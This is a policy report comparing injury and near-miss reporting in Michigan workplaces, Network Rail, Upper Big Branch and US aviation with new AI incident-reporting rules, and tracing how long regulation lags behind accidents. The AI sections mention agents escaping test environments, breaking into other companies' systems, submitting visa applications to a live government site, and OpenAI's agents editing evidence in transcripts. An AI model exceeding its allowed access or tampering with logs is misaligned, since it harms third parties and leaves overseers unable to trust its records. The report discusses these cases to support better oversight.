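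Hospital records provide a stricter test, because few people dispute that an overnight stay is serious. Since 2015, Michigan employers have had 24 hours to report almost any work injury that leads to an overnight hospital stay. *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization* (Reilly, Wang and Rosenman, 2022) compared employers' reports for 2016–2018 with records from the state's 134 hospitals. Together the two sources identified 2,887 workers, and employers had reported 1,260 of them (43.6%).

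That share is probably too generous, because it leaves out workers whom both sources missed. Hospitals had identified 2,238 workers, and employers had reported only 611 of those, or 27%. If the two lists were independent, the overlap formula used for drug reactions would give

1,260 × 2,238 ÷ 611 ≈ 4,600 hospitalised workers.

This total would be too high if some of the cases that only employers reported did not involve an overnight stay, though the researchers removed 257 reports that clearly fell outside the rule.

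The comparison cannot show whether companies hid injuries or did not know they had to report them. Companies with ten or fewer employees were the least likely to comply, which suggests that many had never heard of the rule. Whatever the reason, the missing reports left hazards in place. Inspectors visited 465 of the workplaces, usually months after the injury, and found that 246 had not yet fixed the hazard.

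### Network Rail's falling injury rate

Network Rail owns and maintains most of Britain's railway tracks. British law required it to report "major" injuries, such as most broken bones, and "lost-time" injuries, which left someone unable to do their normal work for more than three days. Between 2005/06 and 2009/10, the lost-time injuries in its internal safety reports fell from 301 a year to 102. Major injuries fell much less, from 98 to 84.

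Directors attributed the fall in lesser injuries to their own safety measures, such as better gloves and a ban on certain knives. But it is hard to see why track work would cause only a third as many lesser injuries while still causing broken bones at nearly the same rate. The rail regulator mentioned the changing ratio between the two in two annual papers before it asked for an explanation in April 2010.

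Under pressure from a trade union, Network Rail's chairman commissioned an inquiry by RSSB, the railway industry's safety body. RSSB published its findings in *Independent review of RIDDOR reporting by Network Rail and its contractors* (2011). The investigators analysed injury data, held 81 interviews and opened a confidential reporting line. Some managers deliberately kept the notice about the line from their staff.

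#### How many injuries were missing

RSSB judged that this kind of work should produce about three lost-time injuries for every major one. Network Rail's corrected records for the five years showed 523 major injuries and 1,040 lost-time injuries:

- expected lost-time injuries: 3 × 523 = 1,569
- missing: 1,569 − 1,040 = 529, or 34% of those expected.

With a slightly lower ratio of 2.7 lost-time injuries for each major one, the estimated missing share was about 27%. Underreporting was worse in maintenance and construction projects, where RSSB estimated that 500 to 600 injuries, or 37–42%, had gone unreported. Other departments recorded more than three lost-time injuries for each major one, which partly hid the gap in the company's total.

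The estimated shortfall in Network Rail's injury reports depends heavily on the assumed ratio of lost-time to major injuries. British construction firms reported only about two lost-time injuries per major one, and at that ratio the company-wide shortfall almost disappears. But construction firms probably underreport too. Network Rail's own construction projects, which mostly used contractors, had a ratio of 0.6 in 2009/10, which is far too low by any of these standards.

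Events in 2010 also support the estimate. That summer Network Rail explained the reporting rules again to its staff and contractors and began checking accident reports more closely. The table compares the next six four-week periods with the same periods a year earlier.

| | 2009/10 | 2010/11 |
|---|---|---|
| Minor injuries recorded | 835 | 801 |
| Of these, reportable lost-time injuries | 32 | 82 |
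| Share reportable | 3.8% | 10.2% |

The number of recorded injuries barely changed, but the reportable share rose by a factor of 2.7, so most of the increase probably came from classifying injuries correctly, not from workers revealing injuries they would once have hidden.

#### Error or intent

Many of the misclassified injuries involved "light duties". A track worker with a sprained wrist who came back to work answering the telephone still had a reportable injury if it kept him from his normal job for more than three days. The accident form asked only how many days the person had lost, so a manager could fill it in correctly and the software would still classify the injury as not reportable.

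RSSB nevertheless concluded that most of the underreporting was deliberate. Some contractors had an unwritten policy of not reporting, and some injured staff received money to return on light duties. This conclusion is less certain than the finding that injuries were missing from the records. It rests on interviews that RSSB did not consider statistically representative, and Network Rail's search of its own files raised the five-year total by only 76 lost-time injuries.

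#### What people stood to lose

Network Rail ranked its 40 maintenance units in a safety league table. In 2009/10, an average unit of 430 people could lose a certificate for 365 accident-free days, worth 4,300 points, because of one reportable injury. Managers of the bottom ten units had to explain themselves to a director. When the company recalculated the table without the injury measures, no unit moved more than nine places, so managers may have feared the effect of an injury more than the scoring justified. Staff noticed that some senior managers' first question after an accident had changed from how the injured man was to how long he would be off work.

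Contractors had more at stake because Network Rail compared them by accident frequency rate, the number of reportable injuries per 100,000 hours worked. In 2006 it had suspended the construction firm Carillion from bidding for new work, and some people in the industry thought Carillion had suffered for reporting honestly. Network Rail's own target for 2010/11 was 0.150. A firm that worked a million hours a year would meet a similar target with one injury, a rate of 0.1, but miss it with two. Some projects improved their rate by claiming hours that people had worked elsewhere.

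By one estimate, temporary workers did as much as 80% of the contractors' work. They had no guaranteed hours and no sick pay. Their injuries were supposed to count in Network Rail's figures, but after a few days a contractor might not know where an injured worker was, let alone whether he could do his job.

Bonuses probably mattered less. A union official quoted in SHP's *Network Rail’s accident-reporting system under scrutiny* (2010) said contractors had failed to report about 700 incidents, and criticised the millions of pounds in directors' bonuses that depended partly on the safety record. RSSB found that no formula linked directors' bonuses to the injury rate, and did not think the indirect link was a significant cause of under-reporting. The link was closer at one contractor, where a single reportable accident cut the company bonus by 10–15%.

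Underreporting also made the next target harder to meet honestly. Network Rail chose 0.150 when it believed its current rate was 0.159, which called for a 6% improvement. The corrected rate was 0.18, so it actually needed an improvement of about 17%.

### Two sets of books at Upper Big Branch

On April 5, 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) interviewed 269 people, reviewed about 88,000 pages of documents, and found that the operator, a subsidiary of Massey Energy, had kept two sets of books. Inspectors and miners could read the official examination book, which by law had to list every hazard. A separate production book, for internal use, described some hazards that the official one left out.

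Associated Press (2011) described two records of the same shift, which officials showed to victims' relatives. According to the production report, the mining machine had stopped because of poor ventilation and a potentially explosive build-up of methane. The inspection report mentioned no gas problem. According to Safety+Health's *MSHA*, it was legal to keep a second record but not to leave hazards out of the official one.

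An MSHA audit after the explosion also found that the mine had had twice as many accidents in 2009 as the operator reported. But even an accurate count might not have given much warning, since the disaster came from methane, worn cutting equipment and coal dust. The hidden hazard records were more relevant because they mentioned the removal of water sprays from the cutting machine, which investigators later identified as one reason the methane caught fire.

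Other sources of information failed at the same time. Managers threatened miners who stopped work over safety, and MSHA received no complaints about conditions underground for about four years, although it ran an anonymous hotline. Guards and dispatchers warned miners when inspectors arrived, which gave the miners time to hide problems. A court later convicted the mine's head of security of lying to investigators about these warnings. Inspectors still found many violations, so MSHA knew the mine was badly run, but it lacked the operator's own description of the dangers.

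### What made the records more accurate

**Audits** work only if inspectors look beyond the employer's paperwork. OSHA audited about 250 worksites a year, and an analysis of the results found that employers had recorded more than 90% of cases accurately. GAO pointed out that inspectors interviewed workers in only about half of these audits, sometimes more than two years after the injury, when many workers had left. The rest of the inspectors' evidence came from the employer. At Upper Big Branch, inspectors doing this kind of audit could have been comparing two incomplete records.

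Reilly and colleagues note that OSHA found record-keeping violations at about half of the employers it inspected in a more intensive programme from 2009 to 2012. Recording accuracy can still be high, because an employer that records 19 of 20 injuries properly is 95% accurate but has a violation.

**Matching employers' reports against independent records** has clearer results. In Michigan it revealed 1,627 hospitalised workers whom employers had not reported, and inspectors could visit some of those workplaces. But it did little to change how often employers reported cases. The share they reported rose from 42% in 2016 to 45% in 2018, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

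Checking ratios is cheaper, and it exposed the gap at Network Rail, which began monitoring the ratio of lost-time to major injuries at its 15 largest contractors. RSSB warned against treating a ratio of three to one as a fixed standard, and a contractor that knew the expected ratio could presumably learn to meet it.

RSSB's main practical advice was to **remove rewards for a low count**. It wanted Network Rail to keep measuring injury rates but stop using them as targets or linking them to bonuses. By then the company had already taken injury points out of its league table. Reporting improved in the same year, but so much else changed at once that nobody can say how much that change contributed. The Office of Rail Regulation's later *Data assurance 2011-2012, Q3 Safety Risk Report* covers subcontractors and labour suppliers, which the previous year's audit had left out.

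People who report incidents need protection, but that protection is easy to undermine. Miners at Upper Big Branch had legal protection against retaliation but did not trust it. Network Rail's confidential line produced 36 useful contacts from a workforce of about 100,000, including contractors. The contacts helped explain why people kept quiet, but could not show how many injuries were missing from the records.

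**Penalties for failing to report** change employers' incentives more directly, as when prosecutors charged Cruise over its incomplete crash report. Network Rail had unintentionally created a mild version of this incentive. In its 2008/09 league table, a unit lost 50 points for a lost-time injury but could earn up to 80 for a good report on the accident, a net gain of up to 30. The same table awarded 600 points for a year without a reportable injury, so a unit could still gain more by staying silent. None of the studies of injury records described here measured whether fines for failing to report make employers more honest.

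### Where AI reporting laws leave room for the same practices

No public evidence shows that an AI developer has deliberately lowered an official incident count, and such counts barely exist yet. The comparison with railways and mines is therefore mostly inference.

Reclassifying incidents looks like the easiest way for AI developers to change the count, because they have to interpret terms such as "loss of control" in California's law and "serious" in the EU's. A company could describe an agent's escape as a fault in the test environment, much as a railway manager could describe a sprain as an old injury. Google's "mistaken identity" explanation for its model's break-ins was similar, although nothing suggests that the company was trying to keep its incident count down.

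Outside testing firms could affect AI incident counts as contractors affected railway injury counts, because a developer's reporting deadline in California starts only when the developer itself discovers an incident. Google learned of its model's break-ins from the testing firm Irregular months after they happened, though there is no evidence that anyone wanted the delay. But if each reported incident brought a penalty, a developer would have a reason to move risky tests to outside firms and ask few questions about them.

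A developer that made a product launch or a bonus depend on a test period without incidents would put its engineers under much the same pressure to under-report as Network Rail's managers faced. Governments could create the same pressure by using incident counts to decide which companies to inspect or buy from. Inspecting some companies at random would reduce that pressure.

Falsification differs in AI because the system under investigation may be able to edit the evidence. OpenAI's agents edited evidence in some of the transcripts that METR examined, so investigators of future incidents may need copies of the logs that neither the agents nor the developer can change.

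The ratio check that exposed Network Rail would be hard to repeat for AI incidents. It worked because the company had to report lesser injuries as well as major ones. The state laws and the EU AI Act do not require developers to report minor events, so a suspiciously low number of serious ones would be harder to notice.

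## Near-miss reporting in aviation, and its adaptation to AI agents

Airliners crash so rarely that a regulator who learned only from accidents would have little to study. Near misses are much more common, and the people involved survive to explain what happened. They may also speak more freely, because there is no injury to sue over. The United States has collected accounts of aviation near misses since the 1970s, and federal guidance from October 2026 applies a similar idea to AI agents.

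### TWA 514 and the system that followed

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in bad weather. A controller cleared it for the approach, and the crew took this to mean they could descend to 1,800 feet straight away. The plane hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told United, which warned its own pilots. TWA's pilots heard nothing, because airlines had no shared system for passing on such warnings.

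The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send reports to NASA. Its analysts read them, remove names and other identifying details, and publish many of them in a database. If a report describes an urgent hazard, the analysts alert the FAA or another body that can fix it. The FAA cannot use a report to punish the person who sent it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime.

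The system also offers limited immunity. If the FAA learns from another source that a pilot broke a rule, the pilot can still avoid a fine or suspension by showing that they reported the event to NASA within ten days. This applies only if the violation was unintentional and involved no crime or accident, and the pilot had no other violation in the past five years. The FAA can still put the violation on record.

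ASRS receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than 2 million. Like VAERS, it is a passive surveillance system. People who have broken a rule have an extra reason to report, so the database is better for learning what goes wrong than for learning how often it does. NASA also cannot order anyone to act on what it finds.

### The collision near Reagan airport

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the FAA, investigated. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) describes the board's job as establishing the facts and probable cause of civil aviation accidents and serious incidents.

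Investigators found that the danger was already on record. Michigan Public (2025) gives their figures for October 2021 to December 2024:

- 944,179 commercial operations at the airport
- 15,214 "close-proximity events" between commercial planes and helicopters
- 85 events in which the two were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

That is about 13 close encounters a day, and a very close one every two weeks. None ended in a collision, so the problem did not appear in the airport's accident statistics for those 39 months.

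NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the data came from a voluntary reporting system "that FAA could have used any time", according to FlightGlobal. The precise distances suggest that at least some of the data came from flight tracking rather than pilots' memories.

#### Why no one acted

The helicopter route passed beneath the approach to one of the runways, and a helicopter at the maximum permitted height could be only about 75 feet below a landing plane. Gizmodo reports that the FAA was supposed to review helicopter routes every year, but the NTSB found no evidence that it had. Officials also looked at near-collisions case by case, so each one might have looked like a lapse by a particular pilot or controller, even though 85 in the same area pointed to a badly placed route.

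People had also warned the FAA directly. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* criticises the agency for ignoring recommendations from local controllers and helicopter operators, and says the Army's own safety processes also failed. Washington Examiner's *NTSB* (2026) describes warning signs that built up over more than a decade.

The NTSB's official finding of probable cause included the failures to review data and to act on recommendations. In the FAA's defence, the number of close encounters is hard to interpret without figures for similar airports. Planes and helicopters often fly near each other in busy airspace, and years without a collision could suggest that the arrangement worked. But this does not excuse the missing annual reviews or the ignored recommendations.

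The FAA also had a conflict of interest. It had designed the route and employed the controllers who directed traffic on it, so evidence of danger was evidence against its own work. Wei and Heim describe the same conflict in regulators who collect incident reports.

#### What changed afterwards

The FAA restricted helicopter flights near the airport within days of the crash. In March 2025 the NTSB called the existing arrangement an "intolerable risk" and recommended banning helicopters from part of the route whenever planes were using the runway concerned, according to Flying. The FAA closed that part of the route a few days later, about six weeks after the crash. It had not done so in response to more than three years of recorded close encounters.

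AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* counts 33 recommendations in the board's final report, covering airspace design, collision-avoidance technology and safety management.

TWA never received the warning about the approach to Dulles in 1974. The FAA did have warnings about Reagan before the 2025 collision, so a better way of collecting reports would probably not have prevented it. Somebody needed to analyse the reports together and have a duty to respond.

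### The federal guidance on AI agents

On October 16, 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published guidance for developers on handling incidents that occur while they train and test AI agents. The guidance uses the Trump administration's term "super intelligence" for advanced AI.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) classifies an agent's significant, uninstructed breach of its operator's limits or oversight as a control incident, even if it affects nobody outside the company. It defines a control near miss as an event that created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident but did not become one.

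The guidance counts an event as a near miss much earlier than the EU AI Act does. Under the Act, an agent's escape may be only a near miss if it does no serious harm. The guidance treats the escape as an incident, and a near miss as an event that almost led to one. The table applies both definitions to some examples.

| Event | Federal guidance | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| An agent tries to leave its test network, but a firewall stops it | Probably a control near miss | Not a serious incident |
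| An agent takes over a software service inside the company | Control incident | Probably not a serious incident |
| An agent enters another company's systems but does little damage | Control incident | Disputed |
| A criminal plants instructions that make an agent steal data | Not a control incident, since someone instructed the agent | Serious incident if the harm is serious enough |

The second row resembles the July 5 episode at OpenAI, which none of the existing reporting laws clearly covered.

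Most of the ten practices deal with preventing and stopping incidents. For instance, developers should restrict what agents can reach and assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses. The later practices cover evidence and reporting. As Hoefer explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), developers should keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what the agents did, analyse the root cause and write a report afterwards. They should also coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The guidance provides channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the three agencies.

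If developers did all this, the government would learn far more than it can from the four brief items in a California incident report. But every practice is voluntary, including notifying the government. The guidance also asks developers to create their own severity scores and leaves a common scale for future work, so two companies could rate the same event differently.

Arrangements for sharing reports are also at an early stage. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published on November 2, still lists information sharing among the areas for further work. Most other countries are no further ahead. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using information available by the end of August, and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

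### The White House demand for disclosure

The White House has taken a less consistent approach through its Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump created in late September.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| Late September | Trump and the heads of leading AI companies sign a non-binding safety accord |
| October 9 | The task force tells developers to disclose incidents immediately |
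| October 15 | The task force asks Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a reporting process |
| November 12 | Task force officials urge agencies to go easier on companies that report |
| December 3 | The task force and companies set deadlines for four goals of the accord |

The October 9 demand followed Anthropic's disclosure that its agents had submitted visa applications to a live government website. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cites a State Department spokesman who said the episode had prompted the task force's first "action".

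The demand's legal force is doubtful, although Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) call it a mandate in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. Fischer and Presta write that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report when their agents break out. The task force relied on threats instead. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, it warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that the official designing the reporting process promised to use export controls and other executive powers against companies that don't cooperate.

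By November the task force was asking agencies to limit enforcement for at least 12 months, according to 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites an unnamed official who attended a White House meeting. Task force officials told agencies at the meeting that existing standards for punishing cybersecurity failures might be outdated and could discourage companies from sharing information.

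Accounts differ on who would benefit from the proposal. The Chinese report describes it as an incentive for AI developers. Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026) describes it as relief for companies hit by AI-driven cyberattacks, provided that they report voluntarily and in good faith. The proposal may cover both groups. Leniency for victims would encourage a hacked hospital to report the attack, but would do little to make a developer reveal that its agent had done the hacking.

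No finished reporting process was publicly known by early December. The new deadlines concern the accord, which remains non-binding. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) mentions only one of them, a requirement to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month.

### How well the aviation model fits AI

ASRS works partly because pilots are exposed to the hazards they report. A pilot who reports a confusing clearance may fly the same approach next week. When an AI agent breaks into another company's systems, the developer's staff are in no physical danger, and most of the immediate damage falls on someone else.

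Immunity is also worth more to pilots than to AI companies. Its value depends on the penalty and on the chance that the regulator would have found out anyway. Suppose a pilot who flew at the wrong altitude thinks there is a one in three chance that a controller noticed, and expects a 60-day suspension if so. Reporting saves the pilot 20 days of suspension on average. But if an agent nearly escapes from a test inside an AI company, probably nobody outside will ever know, so even complete immunity would give the company little reason to report.

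AI developers may also have less punishment to fear at present. Fischer and Presta point out that the main US hacking law requires intent, which is hard to prove when an agent acted by itself. But Hoefer notes that plaintiffs and prosecutors could use a frank report, a problem already familiar from data breaches. Protection from lawsuits might therefore matter more to developers than protection from fines.

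GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, proposes requiring developers to report near misses, including those in training, testing and internal use. It also proposes a trial of legal protections for candid, early reports. This approach seems to suit AI better than a purely voluntary system, though a legal duty will only work if there is some chance of catching developers who don't report. The outside auditors that companies have promised to hire could find unreported near misses if they can search the companies' logs.

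Anonymity would be harder to preserve in AI than in aviation. Removing an airline's name from a report about a common type of plane can hide the airline's identity, but only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models, so competitors could often guess which company a report described.

The choice of agency matters too. NIST is the closest equivalent to NASA among the three agencies behind the guidance, because it sets standards and does not punish anyone. But PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the White House asked officials at the NIST centre, which helped write the guidance, to report to it informally. Developers might be less candid with the centre if they expected the White House to see everything they told it, especially after the threats in October.

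Individual engineers could play a role closer to that of pilots, since they see failures first and may want to prevent the next one. But they have no licence for the government to protect and may worry more about losing their jobs, so a confidential channel for them would need strong protection against retaliation.

Companies that use AI agents are another possible source of reports. Matias and Zhang write that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that half the downloaded agents were designed to work in unconstrained environments. These users could report what happens outside the developers' tests, though they would usually lack the logs needed to explain it.

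Since 2007, US airlines have pooled their flight data and safety reports through a programme that MITRE, a nonprofit, runs for the FAA. AI developers could share near-miss logs in a similar way, with an outside body removing trade secrets before others saw the logs. They have some reason to cooperate, since one company's disaster could bring stricter rules for all of them.

A large number of near-miss reports would recreate the problem that the FAA had at Reagan. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes assessing incidents with the same root cause as a group, even when each is too minor to matter alone. EU rules already require banks to do this with computer failures. When the researchers tried their method on ten cases, its near-miss test flagged an AI agent platform's exposed database, which had caused little harm but could have caused a great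 deal. The test did not flag an alleged plot to make the poison ricin, which the researchers also classed as a near miss.

GovAI would go further and require developers to plan fixes and have someone check that they carry them out. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had resumed its hacking tests two days after a warning.

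## From accident to binding rule: how long it takes

Even an agency that has good evidence and wants to act may need years to write a binding rule. Some of the most detailed measurements of this delay come from workplace safety, where GAO reported in 2012 on how long OSHA, the US regulator, took to write its standards.

### OSHA's standards

GAO examined the 58 significant standards that OSHA finished between 1981 and 2010 and found that they took an average of 93 months, or seven years and nine months. The fastest took 15 months and the slowest, on scaffolding, took 19 years. On average, OSHA took 54 months to publish a proposal and another 39 months to issue the final rule.

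These figures probably understate the delay. GAO started counting when OSHA publicly began work on a standard, which may have been long after OSHA learned of the hazard. The average also excludes standards that OSHA had not finished. In 2012, OSHA was still working on standards for silica dust, begun in 1997, and beryllium, begun in 2000. It issued them in 2016 and 2017, respectively.

Officials and outside experts gave GAO several reasons for the delays. OSHA has to show that every affected industry can meet a standard and afford to do so, which means visiting worksites, usually with the employer's permission. Designing a survey and getting it approved takes at least a year, and consulting a panel of small businesses adds about eight months. Courts also demand more evidence from OSHA than from most agencies. In 1980 the Supreme Court threw out a limit on benzene, a toxic chemical, because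 OSHA had not shown that workers faced a significant risk under the existing limit.

Priorities change too, because the political appointees who run OSHA stay for about three years. In the late 1990s the agency put nearly 50 people from its standards office on a rule about repetitive strain and similar injuries, instead of the usual five, and work on other standards slowed. Congress then cancelled the rule. Some delays have no known explanation. Revae Moran, who presented GAO's findings to the Senate, said nobody had documented why the scaffold standard took 19 years, according to Safety+Health's *A delayed process*.

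Other US regulators seem to be quicker. According to Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012), OSHA takes on average about 50% longer to adopt a rule than the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and at least twice as long as the Transportation Department. Applied to GAO's figure, those ratios would give about five years for the EPA and less than four for the Transportation Department.

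A legal deadline may also speed up rulemaking. Congress or the courts set a timetable for nine of the 58 standards, and those took an average of 55 months. The other 49 must have averaged about 100 months. But Congress had excused OSHA from some procedures for at least three of the nine, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference.

### Four intervals between an accident and compliance

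GAO's average covers only part of the time that people remain exposed to a danger. The full delay has four intervals:

1. **Event to recognition:** someone with influence over the rules realises that the accident has a cause worth regulating.
2. **Recognition to proposal:** an agency or legislator drafts a specific requirement.
3. **Proposal to rule:** the requirement becomes binding law.
4. **Rule to compliance:** companies do what it requires.

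Incident reports can shorten the first interval by revealing a pattern sooner. They may also help with the second, since an agency has to justify its proposal. They have much less influence over the last two, which can be the longest.

### Automatic train control

Positive train control is a system that stops or slows a train if the driver fails to. According to NTSB's *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019), the system is meant to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, and trains entering work zones or passing through a switch set the wrong way.

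The NTSB first recommended automatic train control after two commuter trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, on August 20, 1969, killing four people and injuring 43. It made similar recommendations for decades, but it cannot require railroads to follow them. The technology was expensive, and railroads resisted a mandate.

On September 12, 2008, a commuter train collided head-on with a freight train in Chatsworth, California, killing 25 people. The commuter train's engineer had been texting. Thirty-four days later, President George W. Bush signed a law requiring positive train control. Congress could move this quickly because both chambers had already passed versions of a rail safety bill, and the House version, passed in October 2007, addressed train control.

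The law gave railroads until the end of 2015 to equip locomotives and thousands of miles of track, and to make one company's system work on another's lines. As the deadline approached, several railroads warned that they would have to stop some services if Congress enforced it. On October 29, 2015, a new law moved the deadline to the end of 2018, according to the Department of Transportation. Railroads that met certain conditions could get up to two more years.

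By June 2019, positive train control was running on 87% of the required route miles, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Next Steps for Positive Train Control Implementation* (2019). On December 29, 2020, the agency announced that the system was operating on all 57,536 required miles (Federal Railroad Administration, 2020). This was two days before the final deadline, more than 12 years after Chatsworth and 51 years after Darien.

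#### How many people died in the meantime

In December 2017 the NTSB told the Associated Press that train control could have prevented 150 crashes, which caused 298 deaths, 6,763 injuries and nearly $385 million in property damage, according to KSL's *Toll of railroads' speed control lag*. That is about six deaths a year since Darien. Chatsworth accounted for 25 of the 298 deaths, so more than nine in ten happened in other crashes, none of which had produced a mandate.

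A mandate in 1970 would not have saved all 298 people, because the satellite-based equipment that railroads eventually installed did not exist then and older systems could do less. The deaths after 2008 are easier to attribute to delay. At least 15 people died in three derailments that the NTSB judged preventable: four in New York in 2013, eight in Philadelphia in 2015 and three near Seattle in 2017. Congress postponed the deadline less than six months after the Philadelphia crash, so a fatal accident does not always speed up regulation.

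### Two drug laws and a grounded aircraft

#### The 1938 drug law

In September 1937 a Tennessee company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but did not test its toxicity, and the law did not require it to. The mixture killed more than 100 people, many of them children with sore throats.

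Reports from doctors worked well in this case. On October 11, doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, told the American Medical Association about several deaths. The association's laboratory identified the poison, and the association warned the public. The FDA learned of the deaths three days later from a doctor in New York, and assigned almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the remaining bottles. They and local officials recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons the company had made and distributed.

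The FDA could seize the drug only because of its name. An "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one did not, so the agency could charge the company with misbranding. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal power to recover it.

A bill to replace the weak drug law of 1906 languished in Congress for five years, according to the FDA's history of the new law. President Franklin Roosevelt signed it 257 days after the first reports from Tulsa, on June 25, 1938. Legislators had added a requirement that companies show a new drug is safe before selling it. *Elixirs, diluents* explains that this turned the FDA from an agency that mostly confiscated bad drugs into one that assessed new ones.

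Before the poisonings, medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys. The FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, also pointed out that another new drug, dinitrophenol, was still causing deaths and blindness. Those cases had not been enough to get the bill passed.

#### The 1962 amendments

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and left the market there in November 1961 because of the birth defects it caused. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had used the 1938 safety requirement to refuse approval for its sale in the United States. Most Americans learned from a newspaper article in July 1962 how close the country had come to a disaster. President John F. Kennedy signed a stricter drug law that October, 87 days after the article appeared.

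Again, Congress already had a bill, as Ballentine notes. Senator Estes Kefauver had introduced it in 1961 after a long inquiry into drug prices. Its best-known requirement, that companies prove their drugs work, had little to do with thalidomide, a sedative that did help people sleep but harmed unborn children. The law passed partly because of the disaster, but much of its content came from an earlier debate.

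#### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people. A flight-control program had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of false data from one sensor. Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond if this happened, but left the planes in service. In December an FAA analysis estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it.

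An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the model the next day, and many other countries followed. The FAA grounded it on March 13, after new evidence suggested that the crash was similar to an earlier 737 MAX crash. The FAA used emergency powers, so it did not have to publish a proposal or wait for comments.

The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX 135 days after the Lion Air crash and three days after a second crash. The order applied only to that type of aircraft. Congress did not change how the FAA approves new designs until December 2020, more than two years after the first crash.

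### The cases compared

In the table, "rule" includes laws and emergency orders. For OSHA, the second interval starts when the agency publicly began work on a standard.

| Case | Event to recognition | Recognition to proposal | Proposal to rule | Rule to compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA, average of 58 standards | Not measured | 54 months | 39 months | Not measured |
| OSHA's fastest standard, on air contaminants | Not measured | 7 months | 7 months | A court struck it down in 1992 |
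| Train control | About 1 year | About 37 years | About 1 year | 12 years |
| 1938 drug law | About 5 weeks | None; the bill already existed | 5 years | Immediate for new drugs |
| 1962 drug law | About 4 years | None; the bill already existed | About 18 months | Soon for new drugs, about two decades for some older ones |
| 737 MAX grounding | 9 days | No proposal needed | 126 days from recognition | Same day |

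A visible disaster helped in every fast case, but it cannot fully explain the speed, because Darien and many of the train crashes that followed were visible disasters too.

The laws of 1938, 1962 and 2008 also all began as bills written before the disasters. Congress could vote soon after each disaster because legislators had already spent years arguing over the details. A draft was not enough by itself, since the 1938 bill stalled for most of its five years. Passing a law seems to have required both a draft and a disaster, though famous successes are a biased sample because they leave out the disasters after which a bill still failed.

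Emergency powers allowed the shortest interval, but the FAA had the same powers after the first 737 MAX crash and chose a milder response. The second crash and other governments' decisions made it much harder to keep treating the problem as one pilots could manage.

The type of product also affects how long compliance takes. An airline can ground a plane the same afternoon it receives the order, while a railroad has to install equipment along thousands of miles of track. Regulators can apply a new requirement to new drugs quickly but may need years to review those already on sale. Software is easier to change than track, so developers could probably comply with some AI rules within weeks. For example, they could withdraw a model from their own servers if ordered to, though downloaded copies would remain in use.

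### How fast AI changes in the same period

METR, the nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's agents, publishes a widely used measure of AI progress called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the agent is predicted to complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Agents are often several times faster than people, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may take much less than two hours to complete a task that takes an expert two hours.

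METR's original study in March 2025 found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A revision in January 2026 put the doubling time since 2023 at about 4.3 months. The number of doublings during a rulemaking is its length divided by the doubling time. A seven-year rulemaking lasts 84 months, which gives

84 ÷ 7 = 12 doublings, or 84 ÷ 4.3 ≈ 19.5 doublings.

The next table does the same for some of the historical cases.

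| Period | Length in months | Doublings at 7 months | Doublings at 4.3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 drug law, first reports to signature | 8.5 | 1.2 | 2 |
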